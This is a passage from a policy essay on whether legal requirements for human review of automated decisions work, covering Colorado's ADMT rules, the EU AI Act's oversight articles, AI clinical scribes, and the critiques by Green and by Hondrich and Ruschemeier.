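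The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed deciding what is reasonable by factors that included the size of the harm, whether it could be reversed, the cost of the review and the size of the organisation. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. It also required organisations to record the times of each review and the evidence available to the reviewer, and to keep a written justification.

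One example in the draft shows how a review could satisfy the rules and still miss an error. A shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, but does not have to examine the underlying evidence. If the score itself was wrong, the reviewer would miss the error, and the customer would have to notice it and ask for a correction.

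According to Staney, the adopted rules require organisations to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. The restriction on AI prevents an organisation from running the same system again and calling the result a human review, but it could also rule out tools that make checking easier. The court tool described earlier takes reviewers to the relevant page, but it also recommends an answer, so it would probably be prohibited. The law's definition of automated decision-making technology leaves out tools that only organise or present information for human review, so a tool that finds the pages without offering a conclusion may still be allowed.

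### Duties to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates the system before anyone makes a decision with it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

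The high-risk category covers many recommendations of the kind discussed here. In its guidance, the European Commission gives the example of a system that scores job applicants' answers and ranks the applicants for interview. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

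Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since many of the prescribing students followed the alerts despite knowing they could be wrong. A duty to provide support could do more if regulators take it to include enough time for checking. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 60 per cent of false matches and they worked independently, together they would catch 84 per cent, but only 60 per cent if the second simply trusted the first.

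In health care, official documents often require a check without providing the means to do it. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Only 13 dealt directly with scribes, and these treated verification by the clinician as the central safeguard. The documents also provide for safety cases and checks on suppliers, but they don't define the support a clinician needs during a consultation to notice an invented or missing statement.

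Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction", because the note officially remains a draft until the clinician reviews it. To check that nothing is missing, the clinician has to compare the note with her memory of the conversation or replay the recording. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable standard of verification and protect time for it. The study examined documents, not clinical practice, so it doesn't show how often clinicians miss errors.

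### Whether review rules protect people

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and found that they seldom cite evidence that human oversight works. Those that do discuss evidence usually express doubts, especially about overreliance. He concludes that the vast majority of research on how people work with algorithms suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

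Green also argues that promising human review of every output makes a system look acceptable even if it makes many mistakes or is unsuited to the decision, so an agency adopts it without dealing with its faults. When the system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who signed. The review requirement then gives the public a false sense of security and shifts responsibility to the person with the least control over the system.

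Green proposes that governments keep using algorithms and human oversight, but that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after the justification was approved. He would not allow a system that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

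The evidence for Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms has grown since 2022, but results vary too much between tasks to support a general conclusion. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, while law students with linked evidence were right about most requirements in debt cases. This variation supports his demand for evidence about each system more than it supports his general claim.

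The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Cigna and UnitedHealth both pointed to their doctors when critics attacked their software, which fits Green's account. But to show that review rules cause agencies to adopt faulty systems, researchers would need to know what the agencies would have done without the rules, and some would have used the same system with no reviewer.

Hondrich and Ruschemeier find the EU's distinction between fully and partly automated decisions unconvincing, because both can threaten the same rights. They propose that human involvement should count as meaningful only if the reviewer can verify the output. Her ability to verify it depends on the system's verification complexity, her skills and state of mind, and conditions such as time pressure. They argue that the weakest of these factors limits that ability, so a clear display can't make up for a lack of time.

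Hondrich and Ruschemeier's claim that the weakest factor sets the limit is persuasive when applied to capacity, because a reviewer with three and a half minutes can't complete a twenty-minute check, however skilled she is. It needs more support as a general claim about automation bias. They rely on studies in which changing a single factor changed the amount of bias, which shows that each factor matters but not that the weakest one sets the limit.

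They suggest several ways to put the idea into law, including assessments before a system is used, different levels of review and rotation of reviewers, but they don't propose a threshold. A regulator could set one by testing trained reviewers on cases with known errors at their normal workload. If the reviewers found too few errors, the organisation would have to improve the display, reduce the caseload or stop describing the process as human review. The tests would also supply the evidence that Green asks for.

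Nobody can check some predictions in time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Under the proposal, which makes verifiability a minimum condition, a judge who follows such a prediction may not be meaningfully involved, in which case the law would have to treat the decision as automated. Hondrich and Ruschemeier might welcome that result, but a court could reply that the judge can still check the facts behind the prediction and give it little weight.

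One reason to keep human review is that imperfect reviewers still catch errors. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the system was wrong every time, and the physicians were right 58 per cent of the time. But in the first block, where the system was right 90 per cent of the time, the physicians were right only 81 per cent of the time. If every case resembled one of these two blocks, giving physicians the final say would improve average accuracy only if more than about 13 per cent of cases resembled the last block.

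Reviewers are more valuable when they can get information that the system lacks. The caseworker can phone a claimant, and the official in the unemployment case can ask about domestic violence that the technician did not want to mention on a form. Green describes the same advantage of human discretion, which lets officials respond to circumstances that fixed rules don't cover. However, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cautions that the way a person reaches a decision is not always better or more transparent than an algorithm's.

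This advantage is particularly useful in reviews that follow a complaint. The person affected can point to the mistake and supply the missing document, which makes the check shorter and more likely to succeed. Errors are probably also more common among contested decisions. If 40 per cent of them are wrong, rather than 4 per cent, a twenty-minute check saves the reviewer time on average once a missed error would take up more than 62.5 minutes, rather than 625. This doesn't help people who don't complain, so an organisation would still need random audits to find the errors in their cases.
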